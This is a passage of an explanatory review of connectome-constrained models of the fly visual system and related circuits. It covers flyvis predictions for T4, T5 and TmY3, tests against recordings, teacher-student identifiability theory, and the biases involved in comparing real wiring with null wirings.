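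Physiologists disagree about whether T4 cells only suppress their responses to motion in the wrong direction or also amplify their responses to motion in the preferred one. To test this, they compare the response to a moving bar with the sum of the responses to still bars flashed at each position along its path. A response smaller than the sum shows suppression, and a larger one shows amplification. Lappalainen and colleagues first told the referees that they had found both, because T4 cells excite one another. After a referee pointed out a conflict with published experiments, they repeated the standard comparison in the model and found only suppression. This matches voltage recordings by Gruntman and colleagues from 2018 and 2019, while several other studies had found amplification. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to differences between voltage recording and calcium imaging.

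At the referees' request, the modelers also compared their model with experiments in which other researchers had silenced the inputs to T4. To simulate this, they set the output of one cell type at a time to zero and averaged the results over the models that predicted T4c's preferred direction correctly.

| Silenced cell type | Effect on T4c in the model | Agreement with experiment |
|---|---|---|
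| Mi1 | Response disappears | Yes |
| Tm3 | Response shrinks but remains | Yes |
| Mi4 | Response remains but lasts longer | Partly: the real response does not last longer |
| Mi9 | No effect | Yes |

These comparisons are qualitative because the experiments measured calcium, while the model simulates voltage. They still come close to the test of understanding that Scheffer and Meinertzhagen borrowed from engineering.

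### Receptive fields and time courses

The researchers then flashed light at one facet of the model's eye at a time to map the receptive fields of the cells that supply T4 and T5. Tm3 and Tm4 had receptive fields with a radius of two columns, or 11.6 degrees, and the other inputs had a radius of one column. Both results agree with recordings.

The models got one response to these small flashes wrong: Tm4, an OFF cell, depolarized when a light came on, when it should have hyperpolarized. This does not contradict the perfect score in the first test, which used much larger flashes and the median of the ensemble. This test used the average of only the models in the cluster with the lowest task error.

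The first manuscript showed the single model with the lowest task error, and a referee noticed that its L1 and L2 cells had the wrong time course. These cells should swing one way after a flash and then the other, but in the model they swung only one way. The researchers replaced that model with the average of the cluster, which had the correct shape. The average is a reasonable choice, but they made it after seeing the error, so the agreement for L1 and L2 is weaker evidence than a prediction fixed in advance.

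In *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) found larger errors in time courses when they compared the best flyvis model with 22 recorded responses to ON and OFF stimuli. The average correlation was 0.33, with a spread of ±0.59, so the model matched some recordings well and others badly. Their own model, which covers the whole brain and requires no training, scored 0.84 ± 0.12, but they had fitted the responses of its lamina cells to electrical measurements. They also tested only one of the 50 flyvis models, and averaging several had already corrected the errors in L1 and L2.

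### Predictions for unrecorded cells

The most striking new prediction concerns TmY3, a cell type whose activity nobody had recorded. In many of the best models, it responds selectively to moving bright edges. TmY4 and TmY18 do too, but they could inherit this selectivity from T4, which provides input to both. TmY3 receives no input from any known motion-detecting cell, so it would itself have to compute the direction of motion, in parallel with T4 and T5.

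Lappalainen and colleagues found four clusters of models that differ in the direction of motion TmY3 prefers. In the cluster with the lowest task error, TmY3 prefers motion from front to back or downwards. In another it prefers motion from back to front, and in the remaining two it has no preferred direction. Only the first cluster has the correct ON or OFF preference for every major input to TmY3, while the others are inconsistent for Mi9. Selecting the first cluster's prediction therefore depends partly on existing recordings from the input cells.

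Two referees asked for an experiment to test the prediction. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that they were computational researchers without the means to do one, but that unpublished work in Michael Reiser's laboratory showed hints of motion selectivity in TmY3. Reiser had told them the full picture was more complex. No published recording appears to have settled the question since.

Other studies address the prediction only indirectly. *Direction Selectivity of TmY Neurites in Drosophila* (Zhao, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described a direction-selective cell of the TmY class, TmY-ds. That cell exchanges synapses with T4 and T5, so the finding does not test whether TmY3 can detect motion without them. Seung used the adult connectome to make a different prediction about TmY4. Horizontal motion in the background might suppress TmY4, because it receives input from inhibitory cells that respond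 to such motion across the whole visual field. Flyvis does not include those inhibitory cells, so tests of TmY4 should use both small moving edges and wide moving backgrounds.

The models also predict which stimuli should drive T4 and T5 most strongly. Lappalainen and colleagues searched the film clips for the one that produced the largest response in T4c. The best was a dark disc at the centre followed by a bright edge moving upwards, rather than the purely bright stimulus one might expect. For T5c, it was a bright disc followed by a dark edge moving upwards. Experimenters could test these predictions by showing both stimuli to a fly.

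### Recordings since 2024

The largest relevant set of new recordings covers more than flyvis. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) measured the visual responses of 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning, which Seung had predicted for Dm3 and several TmY types, but surprisingly poor for receptive field size. Flyvis was right about receptive field size in the inputs to T4 and T5, but the poor results from the connectome are a reason for caution about its predictions for other cells. Currier and Clandinin also found that a cell's few strongest inputs tend to be functionally similar and to influence its response disproportionately. Flyvis assumes that influence is proportional to synapse count within each pair of cell types,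 so it might be worth adding a disproportionate effect of strong connections.

Another set of recordings implicates C2 and C3 in direction selectivity, though the published account of T4 and T5 hardly mentions them. Both are inhibitory neurons that carry signals back to earlier stages of the visual system. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reports that blocking either type made T4 less direction-selective, and that blocking both had a larger effect. In T5, blocking C2 reduced direction selectivity but blocking C3 alone did not. Flyvis includes both cell types, so modellers can repeat the experiment in all 50 models and see which show the same pattern.

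Some later work has added new predictions. *Recurrent connectivity supports motion detection in connectome-constrained models of fly vision* (Stefanidi, 2025) described a version of the model with more realistic synapses. Removing the connections between Mi4 and Mi9 in this model made T4 less direction-selective. The inhibition from Mi4 to Mi9 adjusted the timing and size of the signals that reach T4. Nobody has yet reported this experiment in a fly.

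### Withholding parts of the connectome

To find out which measurements the predictions depend on, Lappalainen and colleagues built further ensembles that lacked some of the information in flyvis. In one, they kept all the wiring and signs but gave the neurons random physiology and trained only the decoder. In others, they withheld the synapse counts, the signs or both, and fitted the missing values during training. They also withheld which individual cells connect. These models specified only that one cell type connects to another, for example Mi9 to T4d, and training could set a separate weight for every position within about three columns.

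The researchers compared each ensemble's predictions with recordings on three points: whether cells prefer ON or OFF stimuli, how direction-selective T4, T5 and their inputs are, and which direction each T4 and T5 subtype prefers. For the third comparison, they correlated predicted and measured responses across directions and used the stimulus speed that gave the best match, so the test is somewhat lenient.

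| Information in the model | ON or OFF preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Everything, with random physiology | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| No synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| No signs | Poor | Accurate | Poor |
| No synapse counts or signs | Poor | Accurate | Poor |
| Only cell-type connections and signs | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
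| Only cell-type connections | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Predicting the three properties required different measurements. For ON and OFF preferences, the models needed data on which cell types connect and on the connections' signs (excitatory or inhibitory), and the rest could be random or trained. For direction selectivity, they needed training and data on which individual cells connect, but not synapse counts or signs. Only the trained models with all the wiring data predicted preferred directions well.

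The last result makes sense given how the task works. The decoder learns what each cell type signals, so it can estimate motion equally well if T4c signals upward motion and T4d downward motion, or the reverse. The task therefore can't determine which direction each type prefers. In the fly, the preferred direction depends on which side of the cell the inhibition comes from, and a connection may span several columns with more synapses on one side than the other. If a model specifies only that the connection exists, training can put most of its strength on either side. Including synapse counts and signs makes the correct direction more likely, but the T4c clusters show that they do not always determine it.

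These comparisons also show that a lower task error is a sign of realism only when the models being compared have the same constraints. Models constrained only by which cell types connect had 11,593 trainable parameters and a slightly lower task error than the standard models, which had 734, but they predicted neural activity poorly. When constraints differ, a lower error may just reflect greater freedom to fit the film clips.

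One referee asked how much the method depends on detailed knowledge of cell types, which is rare outside the fly's visual system. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by making different types share physiology. When all four T4 subtypes shared one set of parameters and all four T5 subtypes shared another, the predictions did not get worse. Each subtype kept its own wiring, so the differences in their preferred directions must come from the wiring. But when the researchers merged all the cells into three groups (37 excitatory types, 22 inhibitory ones and 4 mixed ones), the models did no better than those with random physiology. The method can therefore work without distinguishing some closely related types, but it needs more than a division into excitatory and inhibitory cells. The tests do not show how much detail in between would be enough.

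Two other projects complicate the conclusion that direction selectivity requires training on a motion task. Xie and colleagues report realistic direction selectivity in T4 and T5 from their untrained model. But they set some of the model's timing by hand, using the change in brightness from one frame to the next as input and then smoothing each neuron's response with a filter. In flyvis, training has to find suitable delays.

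The other project, a conference poster titled *Training the Drosophila connectome as an autoencoder* (2025), trained the network to reproduce its input. Training on that task had not improved the predictions in Lappalainen and colleagues' own test, but the poster describes a different arrangement, in which the network had to recover the image through the optic lobe's own feedback connections to an extra set of simulated photoreceptors. T4 cells became direction-selective, though not for the same directions as in the fly. Tasks other than motion detection may therefore also produce direction selectivity, but in this case too the preferred direction was harder to get right.

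One referee asked whether an artificial network as sparse as the fly's and with similar general statistics would do just as well after training. Lappalainen and colleagues responded by withholding measurements from the real connectome, which shows that those measurements improve the predictions. The published comparisons did not include a further control, a trained network with the same number of connections but between the wrong cells.

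## When wiring and task together determine neural activity

In flyvis, the wiring and the motion task together left T4c's preferred direction open, and it took a recording to settle it. A circuit of three neurons can have the same problem. Suppose that A excites B and B excites C, and that B and C each multiply their input by an unknown number, the gain. The connectome contains both connections but neither gain. If the task is to produce an activity of 6 in C whenever A's activity is 1, then

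gain of B × gain of C = 6

Gains of 2 for B and 3 for C would work, and so would 3 for B and 2 for C. C's activity is 6 either way, but B's is 2 with the first pair and 3 with the second. Further training on the task can't determine which pair is correct, because both already perform it perfectly. A single recording of B would settle it. If B's activity is 2, its gain must be 2 and C's must be 3.

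In this chain, the solutions differ only in how strongly B responds. They can differ more if A also reaches C through another neuron, D. The contributions of B and D then only have to add up to 6, so B could contribute all 6 while D stays silent, or the reverse. An experimenter who found B silent could conclude that D was active without recording from D.

### Two networks with the same connectome

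Real circuits have many neurons and many such routes, so recording one neuron may not be enough. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of simulated networks to study how many neurons must be recorded. The teacher network represents a brain whose connectome is known. The student network has the same connections but different physiology. Because the teacher is simulated, the researchers can check the student's prediction for every neuron.

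Both networks are recurrent, which means that their connections form loops. A common way to write such a network is

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ rⱼ

rⱼ = f(gⱼxⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the state of neuron i, rⱼ is neuron j's output activity, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i. The function f is the same for every neuron. In flyvis, for example, it sets negative values to zero. The student copies every Jᵢⱼ from the teacher but has to learn each neuron's gain gⱼ and its bias bⱼ, a constant that makes the neuron more or less excitable. With flyvis's f, fitting the gain and bias can also account for an unknown unitary synapse strength, as long as that strength is the same for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses.

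*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (preprint 2024, *Nature Neuroscience* 2025) reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task. A student network can perform the task as well as its teacher while its neurons behave differently, as in the two versions of the chain.

Training the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons worked much better. With recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance. Without the connectome, it failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

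The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe all the neurons' activity. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rises and falls together, it has one dimension.

A simplified case shows why a larger network need not require more measurements. Suppose every neuron's input is a mixture of two signals, u and v, and the connectome shows the mixture for each neuron. Neuron 1 receives u + v and neuron 2 receives u − v. If an experimenter measures inputs of 5 and 1, then u is 3 and v is 2. The input to a neuron that receives 2u − v must be 4, and the same two measurements would give the inputs to ten thousand other neurons. Without the connectome, the mixtures would be unknown, and an experimenter could infer little about any other neuron from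 neurons 1 and 2. Real recordings are harder to use because they measure a neuron's output, which also depends on its unknown gain and bias.

It also matters which neurons are recorded. In the simplified case, recording a neuron that receives 2u + 2v would add nothing to a measurement of neuron 1, because its input is always twice neuron 1's. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first to improve the predictions most. With an ensemble like flyvis, a modeller can do something similar by looking for neurons whose responses differ between models in ways that correlate with other differences between the models, as T4c's do.

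A model can predict neural activity well without recovering every parameter. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) explains that many settings of the single-neuron parameters are consistent with the same wiring, but only some of these parameters strongly affect the network's activity. For example, if a neuron's input never reaches its threshold, a small change in its gain has no effect on the rest of the network. Two student networks can therefore have quite different parameters and nearly the same activity.

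Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also built teachers from two real fly connectomes, those of the larva's movement circuit and the adult's head-direction system, but they still simulated the activity. A living brain has neuromodulators and other features that the student lacks, so its activity might take more recordings to predict, or remain partly unpredictable. Real recordings from the worm offer some support, since its connectome predicted activity badly when researchers assumed the physiology and much better after they fitted the connection strengths.

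### What sparse wiring contributes

The student in this theory starts with the correct connection strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues used their networks for classifying handwritten digits to study what happens when the strengths are unknown. Each original network had six hidden layers of 128 units and no loops, and each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers removed connections in stages while training these networks, which gave them 25 networks at each level of sparsity.

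Each copy had the same connections and signs as its original, but started training with random strengths and resting potentials. The researchers compared how corresponding units in the two networks responded to 10,000 new images.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one unit's responses that its counterpart accounts for. That share is about 72% at 10% connectivity, where the median correlation is 0.85, and about 14% at 80% connectivity, where the median is 0.38.

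Lappalainen and colleagues had expected this because a sparse network has fewer unknown connection strengths. Two neighbouring hidden layers have 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible connections, so training has to find about 1,600 strengths at 10% connectivity and about 13,100 at 80%.

Sparse wiring probably also helps by making units distinguishable. In a fully connected network, all the excitatory units in a layer have the same partners. Swapping two of them, along with their connection strengths and resting potentials, does not change the network's output, so training could give each unit the role that the other has in the original network. In a sparse network, few units have exactly the same partners, so most of these swaps are impossible.

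With noisy strength estimates, the median correlation stayed above 0.9 even in dense networks. The researchers made each estimate by multiplying the true strength by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. They started training the copy from these estimates and penalized it for moving away from them. The penalty had ten times the weight of the digit task, so the agreement probably comes more from the estimates than from the training.

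In the simulation, when connection strengths are unknown, knowing which units connect reveals much more about activity in a sparse network than in a dense one. When approximate strengths are available, the network does not need to be sparse for its wiring to help predict activity.

A sparse connectome and a task may not always determine neural activity. The researchers pruned connections with the lottery ticket algorithm, which usually removes the weakest ones after training. The surviving connections may therefore carry information about strength that a random set of the same size would not. The digit networks also lack time constants and feedback, both of which matter in a fly. The researchers trained the original and the copy in the same way on the same task, while a fly's circuit is a product of evolution and development and serves several purposes.

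### Which connections the activity implies

Researchers can also work in the other direction, from recordings to the connections they imply. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, showed how to do this for neurons that, like those in flyvis, add up their inputs and send no output if the total is negative.

Their simplest example has two input neurons and one receiving neuron, whose response is

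y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Two input neurons with activities x₁ and x₂ connect to a third neuron with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. When both inputs are 1, the third neuron responds with 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, it is silent, so w₁ − w₂ must be zero or negative.

Together, these conditions mean w₂ is at least ½, so the synapse from x₂ must exist and be excitatory. The synapse from x₁ could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, since weights of (0.3, 0.7), (−1, 2) and (0, 1) all fit. If the neuron could also produce negative responses, a response of exactly zero would require w₁ = w₂, and the only solution would be (0.5, 0.5).

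The ambiguity arises when the neuron is silent, because silence rules out only half of the possible values for a combination of weights that a positive response would fix exactly. If a neuron has more inputs than there are recorded activity patterns, some combinations of its weights also remain free. A neuron with 11 inputs, the typical number in the adult fly's brain, would have at least six free combinations after an experimenter recorded five patterns.

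Biswas and Fitzgerald call a synapse certain if it has the same sign in every solution. For patterns of input that are independent of one another and scaled to the same size, they derived an exact condition. A synapse is certain if the receiving neuron's overall response is larger than

W √((s² + u²) / (c² + s² + u²))

Here W is the largest plausible overall size of the neuron's incoming weights, and c measures how strongly the sending and receiving neurons' activities correlate. The value of u is large if the sending neuron was barely active in the recorded patterns, and s is large if it was often active in a way that should have driven the receiving neuron, judging by their correlation, while the receiving neuron stayed silent. In the example, s and u are both zero for x₂, so the limit is zero and the synapse is certain. For x₁, s is as large as c, so the synapse is certain only if large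 weights are implausible, which here means W must be less than 1.

The condition is useful because an anatomist can look for the predicted synapse, and if it is missing, something in the model must be wrong. But the method assumes steady responses and recordings from every relevant neuron. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) addresses the more common case where each session records only some of the neurons. Its method combines the sessions and estimates the weights from correlations between activity at one moment and the next, after accounting for correlations among neurons at the same moment.

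*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) points out that connectivity inferred from a network's activity can change when the activity changes, even if the wiring stays the same. A difference in inferred connectivity between two recordings, for instance from healthy and diseased tissue, is therefore weak evidence that any synapse has changed.

### How partial recordings can mislead

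A model can reproduce the neural recordings it was fitted to almost perfectly and still have the wrong mechanism. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two simulated circuits that add up a signal over time, as an animal might when it accumulates evidence for a decision.

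One circuit was a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to persist. The other was a feedforward chain, in which activity passes from one pattern to the next and the memory lasts until the activity reaches the end. In these networks, a pattern with eigenvalue λ fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. An eigenvalue of 0.99 therefore gives a memory 100 times as long as a single neuron's. The line attractor has one eigenvalue close to 1, while all the eigenvalues of the chain are zero.

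Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a small model with five internal variables to the recordings. The fit was excellent for both circuits, but the model of the chain was also a line attractor. Researchers often treat a network as an approximate line attractor if its longest time constant is more than twice the next longest. In both fitted models, the longest was more than 64 times the next longest.

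The mistake arises because a long chain needs many neurons, so a small model can produce a long memory only through feedback. The researchers proved that a fixed-size network fitted to a linear chain driven by random noise approaches a line attractor as the chain grows. The mistake did not occur for circuits whose connections are equally strong in both directions, and the fitted models identified real line attractors correctly.

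In nonlinear networks, four common fitting methods all produced false structure, including steady oscillations that the original network could not sustain. Adding units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not remove the errors. Qian and colleagues conclude that a good fit does not by itself establish a mechanism, and that experimenters should test the proposed mechanism by disturbing the neurons directly.

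These results are compatible with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recorded neurons can be enough. Their student network had the connectome of the whole network, including the unrecorded neurons, which Qian and colleagues' fitted models lacked. A student that has to use a long chain's real connections cannot replace the chain with a small feedback loop.

### Recovering flyvis from its own activity

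Recordings of every neuron can make the inverse problem much easier. In *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions underlying the activity of simulated neural assemblies*, Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to predict moment-to-moment changes in the activity of simulated neurons. In the process, it learned how strongly each neuron affected the others. For 8,000 neurons, the 64 million learned connection weights matched the true ones almost perfectly (R² = 1.00).

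Accurate weights did not guarantee accurate long-term predictions. In a test with 1,000 neurons, the learned weights also had an R² of 1.00, and predictions of activity still had an R² of 0.94 after 400 time steps. By 800 steps, small errors had built up and R² had fallen to 0.36.

Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, applied the method to flyvis. They simulated the central 217 columns of a trained model, which contain 13,741 neurons and 434,122 connections. They gave the learning network the visual input, every neuron's voltage and a list of which neurons connect, but not the connection strengths or physiology.

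With strong random noise in the simulated neurons, the method recovered the connection weights with an R² of 0.99, the time constants with 1.00 and the resting potentials with 0.98. It also grouped the neurons into their cell types with 91% accuracy without any labels. The noise improved the results, probably because it made the neurons' activity vary independently and so separated effects that always occur together when a film is the network's only input. The method still found the real connections after the researchers added up to four false ones for each real one. It could also predict what would happen if they removed half of the connections.

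This success shows that flyvis's activity contains enough information to recover the physiology that a connectome leaves out. It is much less clear whether the method would work on a real fly, because experimenters record far fewer neurons at a time and often measure calcium instead of voltage. The simulated neurons also follow equations much like those the learning network assumes, and real neurons may not.

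The researchers describe the problem as underdetermined, since many combinations of parameters give indistinguishable predictions. They had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, adjust about 20 training settings to make the recovered parameters more accurate and more consistent between runs. Researchers can measure consistency in any circuit, but they can check accuracy only in a simulation, where they know the true parameters.

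### Why flyvis did as well as it did

The original flyvis models were trained only on a task, not on neural recordings, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that wiring and a task are often not enough to determine neural activity. Lappalainen and colleagues attribute the models' success to the circuit's sparse wiring and to synapse counts, which carry some information about connection strength. Because the counts are only a partial guide to strength, they place flyvis between the two versions of the digit simulation.

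The fly's wiring is sparse. Flyvis has 1,513,231 connections, less than 0.1% of the number possible among its neurons. Because neurons of the same type share parameters, counting connections between types gives a fairer comparison with the digit networks. Of the 4,225 possible connections between types, 604 exist, or about 14%. This is close to the sparse end of the simulation, where connectivity alone was fairly informative.

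Sharing parameters probably helped as well. If every neuron in flyvis had its own time constant and resting potential, these alone would add up to 91,338 unknowns. The model has only 734, including the synapse strengths, because neurons of the same type share values. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory assumes that the properties of individual neurons are unconstrained, so it applies less strongly to a circuit made of hundreds of nearly identical columns.

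The tests of flyvis were also less strict than a comparison of every neuron's exact activity. The flash response index, the direction selectivity index and the correlation all stay the same if a neuron's responses double, because the two indices are ratios and a correlation ignores the overall size of a response. So the two versions of the A→B→C chain would get identical scores, even though B's activity differs by half. When Xie and colleagues compared whole time courses, the best flyvis model did much worse, although they tested only that one model.

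Even with these advantages, flyvis did not determine T4c's preferred direction, and circuits elsewhere in the brain may be harder to predict. In circuits where most cell types have only one or two neurons, sharing parameters within a type removes few unknowns. Modellers would then depend more on recordings, though perhaps not very many if the circuit's activity has few dimensions.

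## Comparing real wiring with rewired controls

Lappalainen and colleagues tested the value of the fly's wiring by withholding parts of it. Researchers can also replace it with a null wiring, a shuffled or rewired version of the connectome, and compare how the two wirings score in the same model. If the measured wiring scores better, they usually conclude that the wiring matters. That conclusion depends on which features of the connectome the null wiring keeps and how the researchers set the physiology of each model.

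### What a null wiring preserves

The simplest control keeps the number of neurons and connections but joins neurons at random. If the real wiring predicts activity better than this control, it is hard to tell why, because the two networks differ in many ways. For example, a few fly neurons have thousands of partners while most have about a dozen, but in a random network all neurons have similar numbers. The real wiring might predict activity better only because of its few highly connected neurons.

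A degree-preserving null model rules out this explanation. A program picks two connections, such as A→B and C→D, and replaces them with A→D and C→B. After many such swaps, each neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs but has mostly different partners. If every weight stays with its sending neuron, excitatory neurons remain excitatory and inhibitory neurons remain inhibitory.

Stricter nulls keep more of the connectome, so a win over them points to a more specific feature.

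| Null wiring | What it keeps | What could explain a win for the real wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Numbers of neurons and connections | Almost any feature of the wiring |
| Degree-preserving | Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Which neurons are partners |
| Class-preserving | How classes of cells connect to one another | Choice of partners within each class |
| Spatially constrained | Numbers of inputs and outputs, and roughly where partners lie | Choice among nearby partners |
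| Shuffled within cell types | Connections between cell types | Differences between cells of one type |

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* applies several of these controls to a simulated larval brain. Its main control is a set of 1,000 networks with the same degrees and weights as the connectome. If these networks reproduce a property of the real one, degrees and weights are enough to explain it. If the connectome falls outside their range, the property depends on the exact placement of synapses. By this test, degrees and weights explain the overall size of the brain's response, but the way inputs travel through it depends on the exact wiring.

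Shuffling can also give a null wiring an advantage that the real wiring lacks. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foraging animals whose brains started from either a simplified fly connectome or a null wiring. After 550 generations, animals with either of two standard nulls were ahead of those with the connectome by about 0.2 fitness units, although fitness averaged over the whole run showed no difference. The shuffling had created shortcuts from smell neurons to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, which helped because reacting quickly to smells was useful in this task. These direct connections receive more than 10% of the smell neurons' output in the nulls, but only 0.012% in the connectome.

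Park then built rewired controls that kept every connection leaving a sensory neuron or reaching a command neuron. These performed about as well as the connectome. Adding shortcuts to the connectome raised its fitness by 0.44, with improvement in all ten repeats, while a similar amount of rewiring that created no shortcuts made almost no difference. The standard controls had therefore outperformed the connectome because of one kind of connection, and their success is not evidence that the rest of the fly's wiring is poor.

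Shuffling can also move the strong connections to different places. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) studied networks based on connections between regions of the human brain. Adult wiring had an advantage over three kinds of null. They then moved only the weights, keeping the connections in place, and measured how much of the advantage remained. Weight placement accounted for 40% to 79% of the advantage, depending on the null.

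A genuine difference between real wiring and rewired controls may still be too small to matter. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether removing two neurons together harmed a simulated circuit more than expected from removing each one separately. In a model of the fly's nerve cord, the extra harm was no larger with the real wiring than with rewired controls. In a model of the whole central nervous system, it was larger with the real wiring but negligible with both.

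### Three ways to set the physiology

Researchers must also choose the physiology of the null wiring. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu compares three ways to do so:

- Reused physiology: researchers tune the unknown parameters until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the null.
- Separate tuning: they tune each wiring on its own and compare the best results.
- Separate tuning within measured limits: they do the same, but consider only physiology that agrees with independent measurements.

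Minnick and colleagues gave their untrained brain-and-cord model and its rewired controls the same published physiological constants. Cho and colleagues trained each network separately, and Park in effect did the same by letting each wiring evolve on its own.

Choosing physiology settings for the real wiring and reusing them for the null favours the real wiring, even if the two wirings are equally good. Suppose there are four possible settings. The real wiring scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and the null scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, so both average 0.7. A modeller who keeps only the settings that work for the real wiring will keep the first two. The real wiring then averages 0.9 and the null still averages 0.7, so the real wiring appears better by 0.2.

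If the scores follow a bell curve, the size of this false advantage is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. λ increases with how selective the modeller is, from about 0.80 if half of the settings pass to 1.75 if only a tenth do. Selection raises the real wiring's average score by σλ but the null's by only ρσλ, because a setting that suits one wiring does not always suit the other. The bias is the difference between these two increases. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.04 when half of the settings pass and about 0.09 when a tenth pass.

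The formula applies when the modeller selects settings by the same score that they later compare. If they select by another measure, the bias could favour either wiring. Liu therefore ran placebo tests, in which one null wiring was labelled "real" and compared with others of the same kind. For all six kinds of null tested, the wiring labelled "real" did better on average, by about 0.016 in models of the mushroom body and by 0.09 and 0.18 in models of the head-direction circuit. In one of the six, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

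Separate tuning removes this bias, but the best result may require physiology that a fly does not have. Liu illustrated this with invented scores for which the true answer was known. In one scenario, the real wiring was worse by 0.045 within the measured limits on physiology, and better only outside them. Reusing physiology made the real wiring appear better by 0.028, and separate tuning made it appear better by 0.023. Tuning within the limits made it appear worse by 0.004, which is the right direction but too small a difference. Liu therefore uses tuning within the limits to judge which wiring is better, but not by how much.

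### The head-direction circuit

The fly's internal compass contains a ring of neurons called EPG cells. A bump of activity on this ring marks the fly's heading. The bump moves around the ring as the fly turns and persists in darkness. Theorists call such a circuit a ring attractor because the bump can sustain itself at any position on the ring. In theory, this requires finely tuned connections, but the measured wiring is irregular.

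In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) showed that the irregular wiring can still work as a compass. They started from the raw connectome and trained the unknown parameters for each cell type rather than each neuron. The network held a heading and updated it accurately over a range of turning speeds. This shows that the wiring is sufficient with suitable physiology, but other wirings might be too.

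Liu tested this with a model of 155 neurons and 400 random settings of six unknown parameters. The real wiring held a bump of activity in darkness with 42% of the settings. Shuffling only the connections of PEN cells, which shift the bump when the fly turns, reduced this to 10%. Shuffling only the outputs of the inhibitory Δ7 cells reduced it to 5%. No setting worked when the whole circuit was rewired.

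The real wiring also outperformed the controls when Liu tuned each wiring separately. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on a memory measure, compared with 0.70 for the shuffled PEN connections, 0.75 for the shuffled Δ7 outputs and less than 0.29 for the rewired circuits. Reusing physiology had exaggerated these differences, with an advantage over shuffled Δ7 outputs of 0.42, compared with 0.13 under separate tuning. No independent measurements were available to limit the physiology further, so only two of the three methods support the result.

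The real wiring still outperformed the rewired controls when each rewired connection could move only between neighbouring neurons. It was also better at updating the heading during turns, and moved the bump the right way in 86% of cases, compared with about half for circuits with shuffled PEN or Δ7 connections.

A more flexible model can work with quite different wiring. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, trained a separate gain for every neuron or for every cell type. With a gain for every neuron, networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring held a heading to within about 2 degrees over 40 time steps, compared with less than 1 degree for the real wiring. With a gain for every cell type, the shuffled networks did better over 200 steps, with errors of 4 to 9 degrees compared with about 18 for the real wiring. These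 results come from only two or three networks of each kind. In an earlier study by Yad with more controls, the real wiring beat 24 of 30 degree-preserving rewirings, too few to establish an advantage.

But the two kinds of network solved the task differently. Activity for different headings formed a round ring in networks with the real wiring and a distorted loop in the shuffled ones. The fly's wiring may therefore be necessary for a proper ring attractor but not for remembering a heading, at least if training can adjust enough of the physiology.

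### The mushroom body

In the mushroom body, the fly learns about odours when dopamine weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells to particular output neurons. One family of dopamine neurons signals reward and another signals punishment.

Liu built a model of this circuit from FlyWire's synapse counts, with 5,177 Kenyon cells, and taught it whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. The score was the share of odours it still classified correctly at the end, so guessing would give about 0.5. Liu tried 200 settings of seven unknown parameters. The table shows the real wiring's advantage over four nulls. For reused physiology, the advantage is averaged over the 95 settings with which the real wiring learned well. For the other two methods, Liu averaged the scores from each wiring's five best settings and compared those averages.

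| Feature disrupted in the null | Reused physiology | Separate tuning | Within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward and punishment dopamine pathways | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, shuffled across subtypes | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, rewired | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, shuffled within subtypes | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Keeping the dopamine pathways separate helped regardless of the method used. This makes sense, since mixing them would send punishment signals to synapses that should learn about reward. Rewiring the inputs to Kenyon cells made no clear difference with 99% of the settings, which fits earlier evidence that these inputs are largely random.

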